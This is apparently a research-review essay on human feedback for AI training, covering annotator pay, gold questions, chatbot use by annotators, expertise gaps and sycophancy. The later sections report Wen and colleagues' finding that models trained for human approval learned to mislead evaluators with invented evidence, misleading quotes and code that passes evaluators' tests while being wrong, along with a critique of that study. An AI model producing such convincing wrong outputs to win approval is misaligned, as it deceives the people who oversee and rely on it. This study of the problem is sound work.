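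Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found a case where higher pay did improve quality. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 inserted spelling mistakes. Everyone earned 50 cents. Some could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, while others received the extra dollar unconditionally. Both groups found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than workers with no bonus. The total cost was about $0.97 per worker with the conditional bonus, which not everyone earned, and $1.50 with the unconditional one.

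Ho and colleagues repeated the test on other tasks. In each, they also measured whether workers who took longer did better:

| Task | Effect of a $1 accuracy bonus | Link between time and quality |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 1.3 more mistakes found, out of 20 | 0.42 more mistakes found per extra minute |
| Spotting differences between images | More correct answers than under any other scheme | 0.17 more correct answers per extra minute |
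| Reading handwriting | No clear effect | None found |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | No clear effect | None found |

The bonus helped on tasks where more effort could improve the results. Workers reading handwriting were already about 95% accurate, so they had little room to improve. Those transcribing speech were only about 75% accurate, but they seem to have reached the limit of their ability, and a bonus would not help them understand accents they couldn't follow.

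The size of the bonus mattered too. A five-cent bonus barely improved the proofreaders' work, while each additional dollar was associated with about 1.4 more mistakes found. Ho and colleagues think this explains why some earlier studies with tiny bonuses saw no improvement. For earlier findings like those of Mason and Watts, they suggest that the tasks were easy enough to do well for low pay, or that the instructions already specified how much effort was enough.

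Uncertainty about payment also improved performance. Ho and colleagues guaranteed some workers payment if they found a single mistake. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it, who presumably worked harder because they feared rejection. This is some evidence in favour of strict employers, at least when workers believe the employer can recognise good work.

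The researchers describe a worker's choice with this formula:

$$U(q) = p\,\Pr(\text{base} \mid q) + b\,\Pr(\text{bonus} \mid q) - c(q)$$

Here $q$ is the quality of the work, $p$ is the base pay, $b$ is the bonus, and $c(q)$ is how burdensome the worker finds the effort. The probabilities are the worker's guesses about how quality affects their chance of being paid. If catching a hidden fault changes neither probability, raising $p$ or $b$ gives the worker no financial reason to look for it.

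Higher pay can improve accuracy when more effort would find more faults, the worker expects the employer to notice the difference, and the reward is large enough to be worth the trouble. Checking a drug dose against a reliable source could meet all three conditions if the employer has planted some wrong doses. When better work goes unnoticed or effort makes no difference, higher pay is more likely to increase only the amount of work done. For example, extra effort may do little to help an annotator judge a proof in a branch of mathematics they never studied.

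### How far workers respond to a pass mark

The target for a bonus also affects how hard people try. In another proofreading experiment, some workers could earn the $1 bonus by finding at least five mistakes, and others by finding at least 25% of the mistakes that other workers found. The article had 20 mistakes, so the percentage target never required more than five. Workers with that target still found 1.9 more mistakes on average, perhaps because they didn't know how many there were and aimed high to be safe.

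Liu and colleagues analyse the same behaviour mathematically. In their model, a company pays a bonus to annotators who pass a test based on $n$ gold questions, and annotators choose how much effort to make. If effort were fixed, a longer test would quickly make the result almost certain. But annotators respond to a more reliable test by easing off until they are only just above the pass mark, where the result is uncertain again. The company's loss, compared with an ideal world in which it could observe effort directly, therefore shrinks only in proportion to

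$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

If this rate holds for tests of ordinary length, going from 20 gold questions to 80 would cut the loss by a little under 60%. The related paper *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes that each gain in quality takes the annotator more effort than the last, so going from 95% to 96% is harder than going from 94% to 95%. That seems realistic, and it means an annotator who eases off slightly near the pass mark saves a lot of effort.

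Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment with 90 people on the research platform Prolific, who chose the safer of two chatbot answers in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like the others. Among them, those who passed were right on 92.2% of the remaining questions, and those who failed on 81.1%. The other 45 saw the same two gold questions with an added instruction to choose a particular answer. The gap was smaller in this group, with 90.3% for those who passed and 83.3% for those who failed.

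Each person answered only seven other questions, so the 11-point gap in the first group amounts to less than one question, and the difference between the two gaps is about a third of a question. Both groups could earn the same bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus improved anyone's work. At most, it shows that gold questions identify careful annotators somewhat better when they look like ordinary questions.

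One of the added instructions also shows how a check can conflict with the task. A user asked how to make a former partner feel bad on social media, and annotators were instructed to choose the answer that explained how. The safer answer, which advised against it, counted as wrong. This is a reasonable way to find people who haven't read the question to the end, but an annotator who ignored the instruction and applied the safety criterion would have lost the bonus.

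### When annotators use AI

An annotator under pressure can also let a chatbot do the work, and then perhaps no human has read the output. Cox reported in September 2026 that companies supplying annotators to OpenAI had dismissed several for this. One contractor said people use AI "all the time" and that it is the quickest way to lose the job. Another shared what they presented as their termination letter and said they had "just needed a little boost". Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox spoke to, said it bans the practice and immediately removes anyone it catches.

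Time pressure probably contributes. A retail expert told Dzieza about a project that required her to write requests an AI model would fail to carry out. When her target time for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, she turned off the monitoring software and asked two chatbots for ideas. She then asked a third to check whether the result sounded like AI and, if so, to make it sound more human.

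These accounts don't show how common it is for annotators to use language models. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked a few dozen Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts, and used keystroke records and a text classifier to estimate that 33% to 46% had used a language model. A follow-up that year put the figure at about 30%, which fell by roughly half when the researchers asked workers not to use one and made copying and pasting harder. Chatbots have since become far more capable and popular, but employers have also become more alert to the problem. There seems to be no comparable public estimate for 2026, and the 2023 studies covered writing tasks, not comparisons of AI outputs.

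AI use is harder to detect when annotators only choose between two answers. Documents that Cox obtained tell reviewers not to rely on AI detection software and to judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work. The signs they look for include repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. A choice between two answers has no wording or punctuation to examine. Of these signs, only speed remains, and an annotator can avoid suspicion by waiting before they click. Speed is also hard to rely on when employers press honest annotators to work quickly.

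Gold questions are unlikely to catch many annotators who consult a chatbot. Liu and colleagues recommend questions that are easy for a reward model to judge, and most of these would presumably be easy for a good chatbot too. If several annotators consult the same chatbot, they will also agree more often, so chatbot use could make the data look better on both standard checks, gold questions and agreement.

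Some judgements might improve when annotators use a chatbot. A current chatbot may catch a wrong date that someone with three minutes would miss, and developers already use AI judges deliberately, which lets them test the judge for blind spots. But a developer who doesn't know that annotators are using a chatbot won't know to test it, and will count its judgements as independent human evidence. If the chatbot shares a weakness with the model it is judging, it may approve the outputs that the human was there to question.

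### Pay in late 2026

Advertised pay varies widely. According to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, the median of 3,262 advertised rates on 5 December 2026 was $50 an hour, and most fell between $35 and $150. At the low end, the site's *AI Video Evaluator* listing offered $12 to $15. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offered $50 to $60 to people with a degree and some experience, or to postgraduate students. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, gives rates of up to $120 for software engineers, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and $400 for civil rights attorneys.

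Pay for the same kind of work can vary widely between platforms. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the median advertised rate for law, medicine and finance ranges from $12 an hour at Welo Data to $300 at Surge AI. Part of that gap is because the two companies hire in different countries, but among jobs open to US residents the lowest median is still only $24.

These figures probably overstate what a typical annotator earns. They are advertised rates from a site that earns commission on some sign-ups, and they exclude unpaid waiting between projects. They also count listings instead of people. A listing for a $400-an-hour attorney may lead to a handful of hires, while about 5,000 people were in the workspace for the Instagram project before Mercor cut the project's rate to $16.

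One reply to concerns about hurried annotators is that the industry is shifting to specialists, who can spend hours on a task, know more about the subject and have a well-paid position to protect. The proofreading experiment gives this view some support, since higher unconditional pay led people to find more mistakes. Better-paid work probably removes much of the pressure to hurry when employers pay for all the time a task needs.

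A high rate with a cap is a different matter. Ten minutes on a five-minute task halves the hourly wage whatever the rate, and the sum that an annotator gives up grows with it:

| Hourly rate | Lost by working five minutes past the cap |
|---|---|
| $16 | $1.33 |
| $50 | $4.17 |
| $300 | $25.00 |
| $400 | $33.33 |

An attorney may be better able to afford the loss than someone on $16 an hour, and tasks with time targets of several hours leave more time for checking. But the retail expert who turned to chatbots had hours for each task, and Katya's third project required more work from her in the same time for $8 an hour less. Generalists also still do much of the work. PYMNTS reports that experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific.

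## What annotators miss without subject knowledge

Annotators who cannot check the substance of an answer tend to judge it by how confident, detailed and fluent it is, and by whether it fits what they already believe. These cues are often useful, because people who know a subject usually write about it more clearly than people who do not. But a language model can be just as fluent when it is wrong, and training on annotators' choices rewards fluency either way.

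The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough idea of how much knowledge matters. Suppose that answer A looks better than answer B by $v$ points but is worse in substance by $s$ points, and that an annotator can perceive only a share $k$ of the difference in substance. The chance that they choose A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v - ks)}}$$

If $v$ is 1 and $s$ is 3, an annotator who sees none of the difference in substance chooses the worse answer 73% of the time. The rate falls to 38% for an annotator who sees half of the difference and 12% for one who sees all of it. When the better-looking answer is also better in substance, all three usually choose it, so easy comparisons are a poor way to tell who understands the subject.

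### Confident answers

The clearest evidence about confidence comes from Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had several language models of the time summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative, to sound cautious, or to change how complex their language was. Crowdworkers then marked each output for seven kinds of error, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, leaving out outputs in which the model refused to answer:

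| Style of output | Crowdworkers found an error | Researchers found an error | Most that crowdworkers can have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The crowdworkers had the order backwards, judging the cautious outputs least accurate when the researchers found the fewest errors there, partly because those outputs were shorter and made fewer claims. The last column is the crowdworkers' rate divided by the researchers', on the generous assumption that every error the crowdworkers reported was real. Even so, their false approval rate was about 91% for authoritative outputs.

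The exact figures are uncertain. The 300 sampled outputs were split between five styles, about 60 each, so the researchers' percentages are based on roughly six to fifteen errors per style. The researchers also knew what they were testing for. But the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for either problem to explain.

Lack of knowledge was only part of the cause, because the instructions told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence per pair of outputs and a median of over £13 an hour, which implies a typical pair took less than three minutes. Someone who already knew the subject could have spotted some errors in that time without looking anything up.

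In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues compared overall quality scores with the errors that other crowdworkers had marked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Annotators also had trouble separating different faults. When they saw an answer to a different prompt, they rightly marked it as irrelevant but also marked it as less factual, although being off-topic doesn't make a statement false.

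Presentation can also change which source people prefer when they see little difference in content. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants agreed about equally with a human's and an AI's comments on individual sentences. But 43.9% preferred the AI overall and 23.4% preferred the human, a gap the researchers attribute to the AI's style and structure.

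### Convincing explanations of code

Programmers sometimes miss wrong answers even though they can run the code instead of relying on how an answer looks. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir and colleagues (2023) had 12 people with programming backgrounds, nearly all of them students, compare ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with answers from the website Stack Overflow. The participants missed 39% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, although they could search the web, read documentation and run code. They could not look the question up on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT.

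Participants got through about five questions in 20 minutes, which gave them about four minutes for each pair of answers. Running the code could catch some faults quickly, but only 2% of the coding errors in a larger sample of ChatGPT's answers were syntax errors. Nearly half were logic errors, and a program with a logic error can still run. Many other answers were based on a misunderstanding of the question, so even working code might have solved the wrong problem.

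In a study by Kabir and colleagues, seven of the 12 participants said that logical, thorough explanations had led them to trust a wrong answer, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missed errors, but they could easily have missed one with so few people, and participants were free to skip topics they didn't know. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a programmer will catch programming errors.

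When participants in the study preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one, ChatGPT's answer was wrong 77% of the time. That rate would have been about 63% even if they had chosen at random, because five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong.

The ChatGPT answers came from GPT-3.5, and 52% of those in the larger sample contained incorrect information. Current models are far better at programming, so annotators now see fewer wrong answers. They may still miss as large a share of them, because the remaining errors are probably subtler and people tend to overlook faults they rarely encounter.

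### Agreement with the user

An answer can also please people by agreeing with them, which researchers call sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for signs of it in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They used GPT-4 to describe the replies by 23 features, such as whether a reply was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and estimated how much each feature affected annotators' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

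The researchers then collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two paragraphs about each, one arguing for it and one explaining why it was wrong. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those an AI model rated as more plausible.

This was a severe test, because the false paragraphs came from a model instructed to deceive, and a reward model selected the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. It tested persuasion more than flattery, since the crowdworkers were judging replies to someone else's mistaken belief. People without subject knowledge did better than one might fear, but their judgement was weakest on the questions where a developer would most need it.

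A reward model trained on such judgements can score falsehoods above the truth. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive falsehood above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. A bare correction can be true but lack the other qualities people like in an answer. The model usually scored a full explanation above the falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time.

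More recent work suggests that annotators' taste for agreement is weaker and less uniform than the 2023 findings might imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault. Using an AI grader, they scored how far replies in three datasets agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one:

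| Dataset | Who chose | Overall gap | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | Crowdworkers imagining they were the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, much of the preference for agreement may have been a preference for correct replies. The gap for invalid claims was largest in Chatbot Arena, where voters judged replies to their own messages and so should have been most susceptible to flattery. A paid annotator with no stake in a quarrel may find it easier to accept that the user was in the wrong.

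Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that if users are usually right in the training data, a reward model may learn to favour agreement in general. Annotators could then judge every comparison correctly and still help produce a model that flatters people.

### How much experts and non-experts differ

Non-experts seem to rate too generously on subjects that require training. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers rated the empathy in messages more highly than experts did, and agreement between the two groups was low (median weighted kappa of 0.33). *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports that non-experts found inaccurate medical answers from an AI about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers, and that many said they would follow the potentially harmful advice.

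The difference is smaller for general requests. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of outputs. On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The rate across all pairs could be higher, because these pairs were probably easier to judge.

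No independent answer key exists, so this disagreement does not mean the crowdworkers were wrong on one pair in eleven. In another dataset, MT-Bench, two groups of experts, the people who built the benchmark and those they recruited, disagreed almost as often, choosing opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparisons. Some of the gap between experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref may therefore be the ordinary difference between any two groups of people.

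In each dataset, both groups of annotators ranked the six models in the same order. But reward models learn from individual comparisons, so a reversal on one pair can matter even if it cancels out in the ranking.

In an earlier test, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024, *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*) gave 209 pairs of answers on topics such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics to trained, highly educated in-house annotators and to untrained people hired from the general public. The groups gave the same verdict (first answer better, second better, or equal) 70% of the time and opposite verdicts only 4.5% of the time (about nine pairs). In most of their disagreements, one group preferred an answer and the other rated the two equal.

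The researchers also compared both groups with an AI judge, mainly GPT-4. The in-house annotators matched it 64% of the time and the outside annotators 44%. These figures cover only 85 pairs, which the researchers chose mainly because the two groups had disagreed about them. This selection makes the gap look larger, because the groups match the judge equally often on pairs where they agree with each other. If the 85 included every pair the groups disagreed on, the gap over all 209 would be about eight points instead of 20.

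### Why matching an AI judge proves little

The 64% is also weak evidence that the in-house annotators were more accurate. Suppose an AI judge chooses correctly on 60% of a set of difficult pairs. An annotator who is always right will agree with it 60% of the time, while one who makes the same mistakes as the judge will agree with it 100% of the time. High agreement with the judge is good evidence of accuracy only if there is separate evidence that the judge is accurate on that kind of question.

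AI judges do not consistently agree with experts either. The three open-weight models that Jha tested all agreed more with MultiPref's crowdworkers than with its experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Jha suggests that this could be because such models learned from crowdworkers' preferences, but did not test the idea. Swapping the order of the two answers also reversed the judges' preferences on 24% to 45% of pairs.

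There is slight evidence that deeper knowledge may lower annotators' agreement with an AI judge. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Allen Institute for AI, annotators with advanced degrees compared AI-written reports on scientific questions. Their overall preferences matched the judge's 65% of the time (39 of 60) on questions in or near their field, and 57% of the time (43 of 75) on questions they had written about topics they knew intimately. But the study had only five annotators, and the difference could easily be chance.

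A follow-up shows how easily an AI judge can sway people. Annotators had flagged passages that did not help to answer the question, and the researchers showed them cases where the judge disagreed, along with its reasons. The annotators kept their original answer only 15–17% of the time. They were more likely to switch to the judge's answer on questions near their field, and more likely to say that both answers were defensible on their own topics. The judge may sometimes have been right, but people who defer this readily are not much of an independent check.

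### Google's change of instruction

Annotators can avoid judging what they don't understand if their employer lets them skip the task. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* described a change to the rules for GlobalLogic's contractors, citing internal guidance seen by TechCrunch. Contractors could previously skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new guidance read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". They were instead to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could still skip tasks if much of the information was missing, or if harmful content required a special consent form.

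One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". Google gave much the same reply as it had about Bard in 2023, adding that the combined ratings help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson also said the change should not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only the parts they understood.

That is a fair answer if Google collects separate ratings for each quality and uses the notes. Someone with no medical training can judge whether an answer is well organised. Any overall rating is riskier, because annotators without that training have to base it on the qualities they can judge.

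Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers, and the better-looking one contains a medical error that only ten of them know enough to find. If the other 90 skip the task and nine of the ten choose the sound answer, it wins nine to one. If nobody skips and 60 of the 90 choose the better-looking answer, the sound answer loses 39 to 61. The developer can then recover the specialists' verdict only by keeping annotators' notes about their expertise and giving less weight to those who said they lacked it. Even then, some annotators won't realize they missed the error.

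Contractors elsewhere describe similar mismatches. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 46% of respondents said that at least once a week they received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. (The report's headline figure of 87% includes those who said this happened only sometimes.) A worker with a PhD said their employer had recruited experts in areas of biology, then given them the same tasks as everyone else. A former Outlier worker with business expertise said a reviewer without it had marked down their response, and that managers preferred them to complete more tasks rather than appeal. Hiring experts improves judgements only if employers give them tasks that match their expertise and don't let reviewers without it overrule them.

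### Where experts reach their limits

Specialist knowledge clearly helps with questions that have a definite answer, and web access is a poor substitute for it. On GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, specialists usually answered correctly, while skilled people from other fields mostly failed even with unrestricted web access and plenty of time. Someone new to a field may not know what to search for or which of two plausible sources to believe.

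Even specialists can approve wrong answers, especially when they don't have time to work through them. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions released in 2025, went through several rounds of expert review. However, reviewers did not have to verify an answer fully if that would take too long. The research organisation FutureHouse later audited the exam's chemistry and biology questions and found that a substantial share of the official answers conflicted with published research.

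Experts also choose what to check based on what they think matters. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed an AI system that answered questions about research papers. All of them compared its answers with the papers, often checking numbers and figures closely. Only one checked the citations without prompting, although others found citation errors by accident. A lawyer reviewing a legal memo padded with irrelevant cases might likewise check the argument but not the citations.

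Experts often disagree when a question calls for judgement. Jha found that the two experts on a MultiPref comparison gave different verdicts half the time. The annotators in the study by Hwang and colleagues agreed on 55% of comparisons, although they spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set of three reports. In much of that disagreement, one person called a tie, and agreement rises to 83% if such cases count as half a match. Physicians who assessed AI answers for OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) also often disagreed about whether a response met a given criterion.

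Hard cases are still difficult for annotators with more expertise. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested this with annotators who had PhDs in the relevant subject and labelled texts for social science research. Their agreement fell from 93% to 60% on texts that divided AI models, much like the fall among attentive non-experts. These texts were not AI outputs, but experts who annotate AI outputs may also struggle with many of the same items as everyone else.

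The most worrying disagreements concern safety. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. Their intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the replies rather than the raters, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. The usual minimum for acceptable agreement is 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

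Interviews suggested that the three psychiatrists were applying different clinical philosophies. One emphasised safety, another keeping the person engaged, and another cultural context. If one psychiatrist gives a reply 5 out of 5 and another gives it 1, the average of 3 implies that the reply is mediocre, though neither of them thought so. Three people cannot represent a profession, and a different three might have agreed more. But the result shows that a developer can hire qualified, careful annotators and still have no single standard to train on.

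Specialist annotators, who often earn far more than generalists, solve part of the problem. They can catch a wrong dose or a flawed derivation that a generalist would have to judge by its wording, if the error is in their field and they have time to look for it. Using specialists does not settle what a good answer is where experts disagree, and it helps little when an output goes beyond what they can check themselves.

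### When nobody can check the work unaided

AI systems now write mathematical proofs that very few people could verify line by line. Mathematicians can trust such a proof if a proof checker such as Lean accepts it. These programs require every step to follow from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, so confident wording makes no difference and the thousandth step is checked as strictly as the first.

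People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they wanted to prove. If it leaves out a condition, or defines a term so loosely that the claim becomes trivial, a valid proof can be worthless. A specialist has a realistic chance of spotting the problem because the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof. Nobody can write a formal statement of what makes a good legal memo or a good reply to someone who is suicidal, so a proof checker can't be used to evaluate them.

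## Whether annotators catch wrong answers that look right

Proof checkers can't check most of what annotators judge, so people still have to catch wrong answers that a model has learned to present well. Wen and colleagues measured how often people catch them. They trained models on two tasks with known answers, using signals meant to imitate human approval, and compared how many wrong outputs people accepted before and after the training.

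### Two tasks with known answers

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of hard questions about long passages, which average about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Each question had two options, the correct answer and the most popular wrong one, and the model chose one and argued for it. Evaluators saw the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was correct. At 240 words a minute, they could read less than a fifth of an average passage. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had produced the answer key, so readers with enough time could find the right answers.

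The programming task came from APPS, a set of algorithmic problems. The model wrote a Python program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write their own test cases and run the program on them. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, about 34 on average.

Wen and colleagues screened their evaluators. For the reading task, they hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork and kept 35 after a training phase, dropping people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mostly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept ten. Some of those they dropped had submitted verdicts that read like ChatGPT output.

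The pay rewarded accuracy. A correct verdict on a reading question earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50, or $60 and $30 an hour at three minutes each. A programming verdict given with full confidence earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong. These evaluators had much more reason to look for hidden faults than someone paid $16 an hour with a cap.

Under the programming task's payment scheme, someone who was guessing would earn $5 on average by claiming full confidence, $3 by claiming 75%, and $2 by admitting that they were unsure. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the confidence ratings for that task unreliable, but the scheme did not favour approving answers over rejecting them.

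### What the models learned to please

One version of the reading experiment used a reward model trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments of the same kind. The other used a reward model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, the public site where users compare two models' replies.

Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programming to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule instead. Because evaluators in a pilot study had tested each program with an average of 2.4 simple cases, the rule rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Its rewards correlated with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49).

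The models' correctness hardly improved, but people approved of their outputs more often:

| Training signal | Wrong outputs accepted | All verdicts that were mistaken | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

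The false approval rates (the share of wrong outputs that annotators accepted) cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The trained model therefore could not look worse merely by failing on different questions. This restriction leaves only about 100 questions per comparison, so each percentage could be off by several points, but increases of 18 to 24 points are still too large to be due to chance alone.

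The share of mistaken verdicts rose in all three experiments. If evaluators had simply become more generous, they would also have accepted more right answers, which would have offset some of the extra mistakes.

### How the wrong answers got through

On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. After training, it was more convincing. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with a supposed quotation full of economic statistics. The evaluator accepted the answer, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

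The trained model also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Annotators can quickly confirm that such a quote is in the passage, but three minutes leaves little time to read the surrounding text and learn that the quote means something else. Real but irrelevant cases in a legal memo pass a quick check in the same way.

Before training, the model's wrong answers often came with self-contradictory arguments. In one, the model explained in detail why the first option was correct, then switched to defending the second. After training, it usually stuck to one side, and its remaining reasoning errors were subtler, such as claiming without good grounds that one event caused another. Evaluators had been using incoherence as a clue that an answer was wrong, and training removed that clue even though the model still gave wrong answers.

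Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those from the trained model could pass every test the evaluator wrote. In one example from Wen and colleagues, a program passed four tests and the evaluator was certain that it worked, though it passed only 26.8% of the tests supplied with the problem. A program with that pass rate would pass four tests drawn at random from a large set about once in 200 attempts. People write tests that are easy to think of and work out by hand, and training had rewarded the model for passing tests of that kind.

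The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (named blocks that each do one job) and more deeply nested loops and conditions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on tests instead, the check the model was best at passing.

Evaluators also used the shortcut of looking for code that would crash on unusual inputs. In one problem, a program must determine whether a cinema clerk can give change to everyone in a queue. The untrained model's program looked back two places in the queue without checking that anyone was there, and evaluators easily spotted this mistake. The trained model's program avoided the mistake but was still wrong, and it passed all five tests that an evaluator wrote.

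### Effort, outliers and a control

Wen and colleagues found no sign that evaluators made the extra mistakes because they tried less hard on the trained model's outputs. Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions for both versions of the model. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, with more variety. They didn't know which version had produced an output, and nobody saw the same question twice.

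Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators in the task-specific reading experiment, 76% in the general one and 90% in programming, so it is unlikely that a few gullible evaluators skewed the averages. If training had made no difference, increases like these would occur by chance about three times in 1,000 for each reading experiment and one time in 20 for programming, which had only ten evaluators.

The researchers also trained models with a reward for true correctness and tested them on 160 of the questions. This time correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less. On programming, evaluators' confidence also better predicted whether they were right. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, since the same kind of training with a sound reward mostly avoided it.

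The control is less informative for the reading task. It rewarded the model only for choosing the right answer, not for its argument, so the arguments were generally unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure, which counted as withholding approval. Fewer evaluators approved wrong answers, but perhaps only because those answers were less persuasive. The evaluators may have been no better at finding the errors.

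### Whether the training was realistic

The strongest criticism of the experiment concerns how the models were trained. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that, according to the code, the model saw only the opening of most passages during training on the reading task. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question, and in 86% to 89% of cases it answered that they did not. The reward model saw no passage at all. An appendix to the original paper omits the passage from its list of the reward model's inputs, but the main text does not discuss this.

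A model in that position can hardly become more accurate, so it can earn more reward only by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The reading experiment may therefore have come closer to testing how well people resist an advocate who has picked a side almost without regard to the evidence.

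They then corrected the set-up for the general reward model. They gave both models the whole passage, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy now rose with the reward, to above 70%, compared with about 50% in the original. When they kept the newer model and prompts but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains much of the failure to improve, and the original result also seems to have depended on the model or prompts used.

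Wen and colleagues replied that the reward model's gaps were deliberate, because a person with little time cannot check a long article either. They added that many developers without the largest budgets also have to shorten texts. The first point fairly describes an annotator with three minutes, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should be unable to read the passage. The paper had presented its method as standard practice, but a developer who noticed this problem would fix it.

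The criticism is weaker for programming. Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. They didn't rerun that experiment, and they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws accounted for most of the effect.

They also didn't show any outputs to people. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly still makes errors, and nobody has measured whether training made those errors more convincing. The original false approval rates are still valid measurements of what evaluators accepted, but the reply undermines using them to predict the effects of ordinary training.

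### What the experiment leaves open

Before the model was trained for human approval, evaluators on the reading task accepted 41.0% and 46.7% of wrong answers, where random guessing would accept half. More than 40% of their verdicts on a two-way question were mistaken, so they were doing only slightly better than guessing. After training, they accepted more than half of the wrong answers. That is remarkable, but it is weak evidence about annotators who can mostly do their task. The programming evaluators began with a lower error rate and are probably a better guide to such annotators.

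The researchers based the programming reward on a study of how evaluators test programs, so the training directly targeted weaknesses in that testing. A reward model trained on ordinary human verdicts would have to learn evaluators' habits from those verdicts, and might learn them less completely. But it would also learn habits the researchers hadn't thought of.

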